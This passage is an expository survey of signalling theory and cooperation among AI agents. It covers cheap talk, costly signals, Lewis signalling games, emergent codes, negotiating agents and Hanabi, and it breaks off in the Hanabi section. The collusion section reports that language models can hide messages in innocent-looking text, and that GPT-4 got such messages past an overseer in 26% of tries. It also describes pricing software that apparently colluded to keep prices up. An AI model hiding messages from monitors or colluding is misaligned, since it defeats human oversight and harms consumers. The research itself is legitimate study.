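# Signalling and cooperation between AI systems without evolved signalling norms

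## What gives a signal its meaning and makes it believable

Signalling means acting, or sending a message, in order to change what somebody else does. Animals signal with calls, colours and postures, and people mostly with words. In both cases, selection over many generations shaped how senders produce signals and how receivers react to them. AI agents now send one another messages too. Most of them are large language models, programs that learn to write by processing vast amounts of human text, which a developer has set up to choose actions and exchange messages to complete a task. Two such agents may meet once, to split a job or agree on a price for owners who have never heard of each other. Whether they can cooperate depends on two things that are easily confused: whether they understand a signal in the same way, and whether the receiver has a reason to believe it.

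Suppose one agent tells another that some software is "done". The receiver may think the software passed its tests, when the sender meant only that it had finished writing it. This failure of meaning can happen even between partners who want the same thing. Now suppose both agents take "done" to include passing the tests, but the sender is rewarded for delivering the software whether or not it passed. The receiver then understands the message but cannot rely on it.

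Giving a signal meaning and making it believable are separate problems. Joel Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that when messages are free, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores them. Game theorists call this babbling. It is possible even when sender and receiver have identical interests, because a sender who is ignored has no reason to send informative messages, and a receiver who gets only uninformative messages has no reason to pay attention. In the used-car trade, by contrast, everyone knows what "in good condition" means, but the owner of a bad car says it as readily as the owner of a good one, so buyers discount the words and good cars may go unsold.

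### Signals, cues and conventions

A signal is an act by which a sender conveys information in order to influence a receiver. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the examples of a tiger that rears up to scratch a tree trunk, leaving marks whose height shows other tigers how big the territory's owner is, and a student who wears a favourite band's T-shirt in the hope of meeting people with the same taste. A cue also conveys information, but nobody produces it for that purpose. A wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that it is easy prey, and card players may infer from an opponent's trembling hands that she has good cards.

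A cue can become a signal once whoever gives it can gain from the response. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, retells an example from the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins. A dog about to attack bares its teeth, and other dogs learn to flee when they see this. A dog without the strength or wish to fight can then bare its teeth and get the same result. Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race to follow, with senders exaggerating and receivers growing more sceptical.

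The height of a tiger's scratch mark depends partly on the tiger's size. Most words have no such link to what they stand for. They work by convention, a shared pairing of signals with meanings that could have been different and that serves each user because the others follow it too. In some countries drivers flash their headlights to give way, and in others to signal that they will not. Either custom works among drivers who share it, but a driver used to the other one may misread the signal. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game to explain how such a pairing could arise without prior agreement.

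The distinction between cheap talk and costly signals helps explain what makes a signal believable. Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked by the receiver when they arrive. A voicemail from a friend proposing lunch is cheap talk. A costly signal is believable because a dishonest sender would lose more by faking it than it would gain. The peacock's tail is the usual animal example, since a sickly male could hardly grow one and survive. A manufacturer's warranty is a human example, since the maker of a shoddy product who offers one will have to pay for repairs.

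### What people and animals inherit

Biologists often define a signal partly by its history. John Maynard Smith and David Harper, whom Smaldino quotes, say that a signal changes the receiver's behaviour, that it must have "evolved owing to that effect", and that it works because the receiver's response evolved too. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for different predators, and those that hear the leopard call climb into the trees without any monkey ever having had to propose the code to another.

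Why the caller gives the alarm at all is harder to explain, since the noise may draw the leopard's attention. One answer is that the hearers are relatives who carry many of the same genes. Noble notes that the Belding's ground squirrels that call are mostly females living with kin. Another answer is that the hearers will return the favour, which requires animals to recognise each other and remember who did what. In Noble's models, signalling evolved only where it benefited both sides, and the signals that evolved took about as little effort as signals could. Repeated meetings can make signalling benefit both sides even when their interests conflict. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) presents a model in which honest signals that take little effort survive between animals with opposed interests so long as they keep meeting, and offers the quiet calls of female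 rhesus macaques as a real case.

Deceptive signals still occur in nature. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators leave it alone. Smaldino explains that this mimicry lasts because, while coral snakes are common, a predator does well to avoid anything striped, even if it occasionally misses a meal. An honest signalling system can therefore tolerate some deception, as long as receivers still gain on average by responding.

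Bodies make some lies difficult. A man who flexes his biceps cannot fake their size on the spot. Blushes, tears and a shaking voice are hard to summon at will and hard to suppress, so people infer a lot from them.

Genes that build a call, a stripe or a blush spread because their carriers leave more offspring. Cultural evolution works through learning and imitation, and can change a population within a lifetime. Smaldino stresses that signals can evolve without selection on genes, and that language itself has probably changed under pressure to be easy to learn and effective to use. Culture also passes on expectations about how to talk. In his lecture "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating by saying as much as the purpose needs, saying what she believes to be true, keeping to the point and being clear. This is why a listener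 who hears "some of the tests passed" infers that some failed, although the sentence would be literally true if all had passed. A speaker can exploit this assumption to mislead listeners without saying anything false.

People also punish liars. They gossip about them, stop dealing with them, fire them and take them to court. Anyone could print a doctor's diploma, but Sobel points out that a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties, so patients can reasonably assume that the degree is real. Once evolution of either kind has made these ways of producing, reading and policing signals common in a population, they are its evolved signalling norms. A stranger can rely on them without having met the speaker.

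### What AI agents have in their place

Because language models learn from human text, they share most of the conventions of English or Chinese with people and with one another, along with many of Grice's norms of conversation. They do not acquire the stakes of the people who wrote that text. Somebody who wrote "you have my word" usually had a reputation to lose, while an agent that produces the same sentence may have nothing to lose. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli observes that human societies reduce their cooperation problems through biological traits, social norms, laws and institutions, and that AI agents mostly lack equivalents.

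The inherited text also makes experiments harder to interpret. Tilli warns that classic games very likely occur in the training data, so a model that cooperates in one may be repeating text about that game. Small wording changes can also shift a model's choices even when the incentives stay the same.

Training rewards partly fill the role that selection plays in nature. Developers reward language models for helpful and harmless answers. Other researchers train small agents from scratch, without any text, using only game scores. In both cases, an agent learns the signals that were rewarded with its training partners or by its graders, who may be very different from the partner it meets later. Tilli doubts that the good behaviour of current models reveals much about agents that developers will train for other purposes.

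Writing another sentence takes a language model almost no effort, whether the sentence is true or false. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the used-car problem to the protocols through which agents tell each other what they can do. These protocols treat advertised abilities as true and unchanging, so reliable agents have no way to stand out, and work drifts towards the agents that overclaim most confidently.

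Reputation can make an agent's signals more believable, but it needs an identity that lasts. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats a good name as capital, which its owner can preserve through honest work or cash in through a profitable betrayal. Honest work is the better choice only if betrayal would lose the owner future business. An owner who can replace a disgraced agent with one under a new name loses little, and where identities are easy to create, one owner can also run many agents at once. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) notes that most current agent systems treat each interaction as if it were the first, so often there is no record on which to base a reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of the field, expects agents to enjoy little trust by default, partly because those who deploy them can so easily create and destroy them.

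Software has some advantages over people, though. Others can in principle read an agent's code before they deal with it. A developer can build an agent that erases a secret after use, which a human negotiator can't promise to do. Copying undermines reputation, but it also means that an agent will often face a near-duplicate of itself and may be able to infer something about its partner's choice from its own.

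### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Two games come up again and again in experiments on these questions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs (the row player's first) it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

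Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Games with this structure, for two players or for many, are called social dilemmas. A free message is of little use in a single round, because a player who hopes to collect the 5 would say "I will cooperate" just as a sincere player would.

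In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but it is a small meal. A stag feeds both well, but catching it takes both hunters, and one who tries alone gets nothing. If each expects the other to hunt stag, both do best by hunting stag. If either has doubts, the hare is safer. Hunting stag together and each hunting hare are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the hunters expect of each other. Talking is therefore more likely to work here, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects the other to act on it has every reason to hunt stag. Experimenters have asked language models directly when such a promise deserves belief.

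### How much a free message can carry

Most advice is given between parties whose interests only partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a message can convey in such cases when sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff.

Suppose a project needs some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Only the sender knows the amount, and the receiver decides how much to spend. The receiver wants to spend exactly what the project needs, but the sender wants it to spend 0.12 more. Economists call this gap the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual spending and the spending it wanted.

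Exact reports cannot last in this setting. If the receiver took every figure at face value, a sender who saw 0.40 would report 0.52. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.12, the sender would add 0.24, and so on upwards. Something coarser can last, however. Let the sender have two messages, "low" and "high", and let x be the amount at which it switches from one to the other. On hearing "low", the receiver knows only that the amount lies between 0 and x, and does best to spend the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "high" it spends (1 + x)/2. A sender who has seen exactly x must find the two messages equally good, or it would shift the boundary. Its favourite spending, x + 0.12, therefore has to lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

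x + 0.12 = x/2 + 0.25, which gives x = 0.26.

"Low" now means anything up to 0.26 and leads to spending of 0.13, while "high" means anything above 0.26 and leads to spending of 0.63. A sender who has seen 0.20 wants spending of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it says "low". A sender who has seen 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it says "high". Both tell the truth because they can't exaggerate slightly with only two words, and a large exaggeration would push spending too far above what they want.

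A third message does not fit, because the same halfway condition makes every interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48. With three intervals, the second would be 0.48 longer than the first and the third 0.96 longer than the first, and these additions alone total more than 1. A smaller bias allows more messages, up to three at a bias of 0.08, four at 0.04 and seven at 0.01. At 0.25 or above, even two messages do not fit, and only babbling is possible.

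The sender's incentive to misreport leaves the sender itself worse off. Its average loss in the two-message equilibrium is about 0.050, compared with 0.014 if it could bind itself to report the exact amount. The receiver would also gain from that commitment. They can't reach this outcome by talking, because a promise to be exact would itself be cheap talk.

Language models behave differently as senders. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the amount, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. By default, the models mostly announced the true amount plus their bias. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the pooled score at a bias of 0.12 was 0.82, excluding one model that kept breaking the format. The equilibrium prediction is 0.18. Human subjects in laboratory versions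 of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

The study is weak evidence that the models are honest advisers, because its receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, and it simply subtracted the constant exaggeration. With such a receiver, the coarse equilibrium messages would have left the sender worse off than full disclosure did. The newer reasoning models could also produce the strategic answer when the prompt specified the number of intervals. Between 20% and 99% of their messages then named a correct interval, depending on the model and the bias, while models without reasoning training almost never named one. So some models can send strategic messages but did not do so in a game where it would not have benefited them.

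### Why the difference in cost keeps a signal honest

In Crawford and Sobel's model, messages carry information because senders who have observed different values want different responses. If all senders want the same response, talk alone conveys nothing. For example, every job applicant, able or not, wants the higher wage and will say whatever brings it, so the employer learns nothing from it. Spence (1973) proposed in *Job Market Signaling* that education could carry the information instead.

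Suppose an employer pays 1 more to applicants it believes are able, and it treats anyone with at least y units of schooling as able. Schooling in this model teaches nothing useful for the job, but each unit costs an able applicant 0.5 in money and effort and a less able applicant 2. An able applicant will get the schooling if 0.5y is less than the gain of 1, so y must be below 2. A less able applicant will stay away if 2y is more than 1, so y must be above 0.5. Any requirement between 0.5 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and each new hire confirms the employer's belief. Spence used unit costs of 0.5 and 1, which give a narrower range of 1 to 2.

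If schooling instead costs everyone the same, say 1 per unit, then all applicants get the diploma when the employer requires less than one unit, and none do when it requires more. Raising the cost for everyone changes the point at which applicants give up, but it never helps the employer distinguish one kind of applicant from the other, so expense alone doesn't make the diploma believable.

Honest senders don't have to spend much either. If schooling is free for the able and still costs the rest 2 per unit, any requirement above 0.5 units separates the two groups, and those who send the signal spend nothing on it. Workers can also face the same cost but differ in what they gain. If a unit costs everyone 1, but the job is worth 2 to an able worker and only 0.5 to one who will soon lose it, requirements between 0.5 and 2 units separate them. Both versions work because a liar would lose more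 than they gained by sending the signal.

Biologists argued over this point for decades. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that animal signals are reliable because they are a burden. On this view, the peacock's tail proves its owner's quality by showing that he can bear the waste. Few of Zahavi's colleagues were convinced until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and declared the principle vindicated. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that honesty in Grafen's model doesn't depend on waste. Each extra bit of display costs low-quality males more than high-quality males, and each male invests as much as suits his condition. They also cite later theory showing that the costs honest signallers actually bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. Smaldino's encyclopedia article still presents the tail as the archetype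 of a costly signal, and it may well be one, but "reliable because costly" is wrong as a general principle, as the example of the applicants who all pay 1 per unit shows.

Such signals can still be wasteful. A requirement of 0.6 units sorts applicants as well as one of 1.9, but costs the able 0.30 instead of 0.95. Suppose half of the applicants are able. Without signalling, an employer who cannot tell them apart would pay everyone the average, 0.5 above the lower wage. If the requirement exceeds one unit, the able end up less than 0.5 above the lower wage after paying for their schooling, and the others get only the lower wage, so both groups are worse off than without the signal.

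Spence remarks that signalling costs stand in for reputation among people who enter a market too rarely to build one. Software agents with disposable names are in a similar position. A flat fee on every message would not help by itself, since honest and dishonest agents would pay the same. A deposit that an agent loses if its claim proves false would help, because an honest agent expects to get it back. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes adding a layer of signalling, screening and reputation to existing agent protocols. The proposal depends on an overclaim costing more to keep up than it earns. How high that cost must be in a real network had not yet been measured.

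Proof is the extreme case of a signal that is hard to fake, because a false message is impossible to send. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least at a certain level by playing at that level. When senders can prove their quality and all of them want to be rated highly, the best will do so at once. The best of those who remain then gain by proving theirs, because otherwise they would be taken for the average of that group. This continues down the line until silence reveals that a sender's quality is low.

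Machine-readable code might let AI agents prove things about themselves that people never could, such as what they will do in a given case. Hammond and colleagues discuss theoretical work in which agents reach better outcomes by revealing private information on agreed conditions, but say that most such results are still only theoretical. A partner that can read the billions of numbers inside a neural network is still far from knowing how the network will act. It must also make sure that the program it inspected is the one it is dealing with.

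### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds, according to the agents' objectives and whether they are meant to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one demonstration, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on different rules of the road. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the two specialists failed in 31 of 40. Each specialist was competent and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but their conventions did not match.

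The survey defines conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with different goals settle for one outcome when another would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Examples include mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ruin of a shared resource. In a 2024 test called GovSim, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Agents in such a test can understand each other's promises, but they also need reasons to believe them.

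Collusion is cooperation that others have good reason not to want. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices up. Language models can also hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text. In one 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got such messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and models did better when they shared background knowledge the overseer lacked.

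## Agents that learn to signal from nothing

Language models that hide messages in ordinary text can build on words they already share. Other artificial agents start with meaningless signals, which can acquire meaning only through the agents' own trial and error. Researchers usually study these agents in variants of the signalling game from David Lewis's book *Convention*.

### Lewis's signalling game

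One player, the sender, observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of a fixed set of signals. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both players win if the receiver chooses the one act that suits the state, and otherwise neither does. Their interests are identical, so their only problem is coordinating on what the signals mean. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a sexton who shows lanterns to tell colonists whether an invasion is coming by land or by sea.

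Suppose the sexton can show one lantern or two. His strategy assigns a signal to each state, so he has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. The colonists' strategy assigns an act to each signal, so they also have four, which gives 16 pairs. Two pairs always succeed because both sides use one lantern for land and two for sea, or both use the reverse. Two always fail because the sexton uses one of these codes and the colonists use the other. In the remaining 12, at least one side always does the same thing, and they succeed half the time.

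With n states, signals and acts, each player has nⁿ strategies, but only n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) pairs communicate perfectly:

| States | Strategies per player | Strategy pairs | Perfect pairs | Perfect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 6 | about 1 in 122 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 | 24 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 281 trillion | 40,320 | about 1 in 7 billion |

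All the perfect codes are equally good, so the players have no reason within the game to prefer one. Players who could talk beforehand would pick one. Otherwise they may never find one, because babbling is also an equilibrium. For example, the sexton might always show one lantern while the colonists always prepare for a land attack.

### Learning with urns

The philosopher Brian Skyrms and several co-authors asked how simple a learner could be and still find a code. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) analysed a scheme in which neither player needs to know that the other exists. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. In every round the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver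 draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both then put their balls back. After a win, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn, and after a loss they add nothing.

Suppose the first attack comes by sea, the sexton happens to draw "two lanterns", and the colonists happen to draw "sea". After this win, the probability that the sexton signals a sea attack with two lanterns rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the probability that colonists who see two lanterns prepare for a sea attack. The win also makes one lantern the better signal for a land attack, because the colonists would still prepare for land half the time if they saw one lantern, but only 1/3 of the time if they saw two. The sexton is therefore more likely to win, and to add a ball, when he signals a land attack with one lantern.

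Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states this process approaches perfect success with probability 1, and that it is equally likely to arrive at either code. Their proof follows a quantity Q, computed from the sexton's balls:

Q = (share for land, one lantern) × (share for sea, two lanterns) − (share for land, two lanterns) × (share for sea, one lantern).

Q is zero when the signals carry no information. Once Q moves away from zero, learning tends to push it further in the same direction. Babbling is therefore unstable, and any chance bias towards one of the codes tends to grow.

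### When one signal covers two states

With three or more states, the same learners can get stuck. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn scheme for a million rounds at a time. It failed to approach a perfect code in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. In one failed run with three states, the sender's urns finally held these numbers of balls:

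| | Signal 0 | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 186,293 | 3 | 146,829 |
| **State B** | 1 | 206,214 | 1 |
| **State C** | 2 | 126,805 | 1 |

The sender uses signals 0 and 2 for state A and signal 1 for both B and C. The receiver chooses A after signal 0 or 2. After signal 1, it chooses B 62% of the time and C 38% of the time. The pair therefore always succeeds in state A and succeeds at those rates in B and C, for an average of 2/3. Game theorists call such a code partial pooling.

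Neither player can repair it alone. If the sender used signal 2 for state C, the receiver would choose A and both would lose. If the receiver answered signal 2 with C, it would also lose, because the sender uses that signal only for A. They would have to change together and keep succeeding long enough to outweigh more than 100,000 balls.

More practice hardly helps. In Barrett's four-state game, 19 of 100 runs were still failing after 100 million rounds. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proved that these failures can be permanent. The chance of success rises on average as the players learn, but they may settle on any code that uses every signal and covers every state, as long as no state with several signals shares any of them with another state. With eight states, seven could share one signal while the eighth uses the other seven, and the players would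 then succeed only a quarter of the time. Such extreme cases must be rare, since none of Barrett's 1,000 eight-state runs ended with a success rate below 50%.

Success depends heavily on the learning rule, the number of signals and how often each state occurs. When Barrett's players also removed a ball after each loss, the success rate among four-state runs rose from 78% to 99%. In the eight-state game, the same penalty cut the share of runs that approached a perfect code from 41% to 19%. Adding two balls for a win and removing one for a loss raised that share to 89%. Giving players a fourth signal for three states cut failures from 12% to 1.5%. When one of three states occurred 80% of the time, none of 100 runs found a perfect code, probably because a receiver that always chooses the act that suits the common state already wins 80% of its rounds.

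### Neural networks invent codes

An urn player needs a separate urn for every situation, which is impractical when the situations are photographs, but a neural network can generalise from one photograph to another. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the network so that choices which led to reward become more likely. Signalling is harder to get started with networks than with urns, though. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which untrained agents babble and neither side gains by being the first to stop.

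The problem is worse if signalling takes time or effort. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, and the team earns 1 point when the listener guesses correctly and 0.5 when the speaker does something else instead of signalling. A silent team averages 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so signalling beats silence only if the listener understands more than 60% of signals. A team that improves from 10% to 30% still earns less than a silent one, so learning doesn't reinforce the improvement. Cope and McBurney address this by mixing in useful signals from an outside source. The listener learns to respond to those signals, and the speaker can then imitate them. In their simulations, this helped both evolving and learning agents.

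*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes two methods for training agents to signal. One test was a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by leaving its light on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has visited the room, and lose if the announcement is wrong. In the first method, each agent learned by trial and error which actions and switch positions led to reward. The second method treated the switch as a continuous dial during training, so the program could trace the receiver's error back through the dial and correct the sender's network directly. After training, the dial became an ordinary switch again.

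With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. In the code the second method produced, "on" came to mean that one prisoner had visited before and "off" that two had. With four prisoners, agents that learned by trial and error in separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. The best results came from combining the dial with a single network shared by all the agents. Both the dial and the shared network require one trainer with access to every agent. When two companies' agents meet on the internet, no single trainer would normally have that access.

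Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, adapted Lewis's game to photographs. The sender and receiver saw the same two pictures, but only the sender knew which was the target, and it could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After training, the pairs succeeded in 99% to 100% of games. One type of sender succeeded with just two symbols, although the pictures showed 463 kinds of object. The symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. Those categories don't distinguish a cat from a dog, so the symbols probably also expressed a comparison between the two pictures, such as "the more animal-like one".

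To bring the code closer to English, the researchers had the sender alternate between playing the game and learning the usual names of objects. People who then saw its words next to new pairs of pictures chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They often chose correctly even when the word was only loosely related to the picture, such as "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

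Agents can succeed in the game with a code that people can't follow. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that most codes invented in their two-agent game led to nearly perfect rewards but were neither interpretable nor compositional. In a compositional language, the meaning of a message comes from its parts, as with "red square" in English. Tighter restrictions on how the agents could communicate made their codes more like human language. This fits the counting argument about Lewis's game, which is that many codes lead to the same reward and few resemble one a person would choose.

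### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

The agents in these experiments all wanted the same outcome as their partners. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested agents that wanted different outcomes. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately valued each type of item at between 0 and 10. They took turns making offers until one accepted the other's latest offer, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because if the agents knew which turn was last, one could wait and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

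The researchers could open two channels. One displayed the actual offers, which bound whoever made them. The other carried cheap talk, in strings of symbols with no built-in meaning. With the offer channel closed, an agent still made offers, but its partner had to accept or refuse them unseen. "Selfish" agents trained on their own reward, and "prosocial" ones on the sum of both rewards. The figures below give the agents' joint reward as a share of the maximum possible:

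| Agents | Neither channel | Free symbols only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| **Prosocial** | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents could bargain when they saw each other's offers. In one exchange, the last offer was worth 37 points to one agent and 35 to the other, out of a joint maximum of 77. When they could send only symbols with no preset meaning, selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol and demanded everything. Prosocial agents divided the work. One described its values, and the other compared them with its own and worked out the best split. A separate network could predict the describing agent's private values from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance and at most 25% for selfish agents.

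Cao and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that language needs cooperation to emerge. Prosocial agents did worse with both channels open than with neither, although their interests were identical. The researchers blame training difficulties, which could also explain part of the selfish agents' failure. They also say that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts no communication once interests differ by a finite amount, but in the project-budget example "low" and "high" stayed informative despite a bias of 0.12. Each negotiation was also a one-off, and Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would make free messages more reliable, because an agent could punish a partner whose words and offers did not match. However, the 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports a similar failure among self-interested agents in social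 dilemmas that unfold over many moves, so the problem is not unique to this game.

In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. Name tags let it tell them apart. When the agent was selfish, moved first, saw only offers and had one prosocial partner in the community, name tags raised its reward against that partner from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum. Lasting identities can therefore help agents find partners to exploit as well as partners to trust.

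Language models, by contrast, start with a shared language. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested pairs of them in a negotiation over limited supplies. Under competitive conditions, conversation raised joint efficiency from 18% to 63%. Much of this gain probably came from avoiding clashes that neither side wanted, because without conversation the agents claimed more than the supply in nearly four out of five rounds.

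### Informative messages that nobody uses

A message may accurately predict its sender's next move and still communicate nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change what the receiver does.

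They trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, sent each other a symbol and then acted at the same moment. To measure signalling, the researchers computed the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own action a:

I = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

This measure is zero if the message gives no clue to the action, and it can reach 0.69 when there are two possible actions. The agents scored 0.20, and one of them seemed to be announcing its moves. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that what an agent sent could have no effect, and the score was still 0.20.

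The announcements came from the design of the network. Each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal layer, and training the agent to act well made that layer sort situations by the best action. Any message produced from the layer would therefore tend to vary with the action. The score was still 0.17 when the researchers left the message-producing part untrained, but it fell to 0.03 when messages had their own network. Biologists would call these messages cues, because the agents had not learned to send them for their effect on other agents.

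The receivers gained little from the messages because they could predict the partner's move about as well from the payoffs. When the researchers swapped one message for another in 1,000 test games, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight.

Lowe and colleagues recommend this kind of substitution as a test of listening. Switching the channel off can mislead, because a network may perform badly on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages were useless. They also accept a higher reward after training with a channel as evidence that agents use it. Cao's prosocial negotiators meet that standard, though their reward rose only from 0.95 to 0.99.

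### Which codes learning can reach

Whether learners settle on a code also depends on how strongly incentives favour keeping it. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied players that repeatedly adjust their strategies in the direction that would raise their payoffs. The games include some where sender and receiver want different things, such as Spence's job market. In experiments with two types of sender, standard algorithms reliably reached strict equilibria, in which each type of sender has one best signal and the receiver has one best response to each signal.

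The researchers proved that an equilibrium in which every type sends a different signal is strict if and only if it has a form of local stability, meaning that players close to the equilibrium have incentives to move back towards it. Two families of learning algorithm are therefore certain to converge to a strict equilibrium of this kind if they start close enough. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for players that start far away.

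The perfect codes in Lewis's game are strict equilibria, which helps explain why learners stay with one once they find it. Partial pooling is not strict, because a receiver that gets the shared signal does equally well by guessing either state. Barrett's urn players still got stuck in it, so we can't predict from strictness alone where every kind of learner will end up. Learners can also converge without communicating. In games whose only equilibrium was for all senders to use the same signal, every algorithm tested found it, and the receiver learned nothing about the sender. Most of the algorithms failed to settle when the only equilibrium required some senders to vary their signals at random.

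In a study published in *Computational Linguistics*, teams in Brussels and Namur extended invented vocabularies to many kinds of data. The agents start without words or a fixed code, as Zhang Jiaxin reported in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). They meet in pairs, invent words, and adjust the concept behind each word according to whether communication succeeded. Over many meetings, a shared vocabulary spreads through the whole population. The researchers tested the method on 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, NASA's data on planets outside the solar system, and images of birds and faces.

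The practical motive for this work is that human words, which grew out of human senses, may suit laser scanners, infrared cameras or sonar badly, and even two sensors of the same type can give different readings. The agents formed working vocabularies for many kinds of data, but Zhang's article gives no success rates that allow comparison with earlier systems. Unlike the opaque codes that Kottur and colleagues described, these words can be inspected, because each stands for a typical pattern in the sensor readings and a person can look up the measurements behind it.

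## The card game Hanabi: conventions that fail with strangers

Researchers mostly tested those invented codes between agents that had learned them together. The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of how an agent plays with a partner it did not train with. Its players share one score and the rules don't allow false hints, so players can trust the hints they receive. Teams fail because one player infers something from a hint that the other did not mean, or misses something the other did mean.

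### What a hint can carry

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, which makes 50 cards. Players see every hand but their own. On her turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules it scores zero if it loses all its lives.

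In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the colour and number of all 25 cards the team needs, so good players have to communicate more than the literal content of their hints.

Suppose Ann can give a hint to Ben or Carol. Ben holds a red 1, which he could play, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has one. Carol holds a playable blue 1. Ann points out Ben's red card. Ben learns only the card's colour from the hint itself, but Ann could have told Carol about her blue 1 instead, so he can infer that his red card is worth playing. He may also infer that he holds another 1 that he should not play, since Ann would otherwise have had no reason to name the colour instead of the number. In Grice's account of conversation, listeners reason in the same way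 about what a cooperative speaker chose to say.

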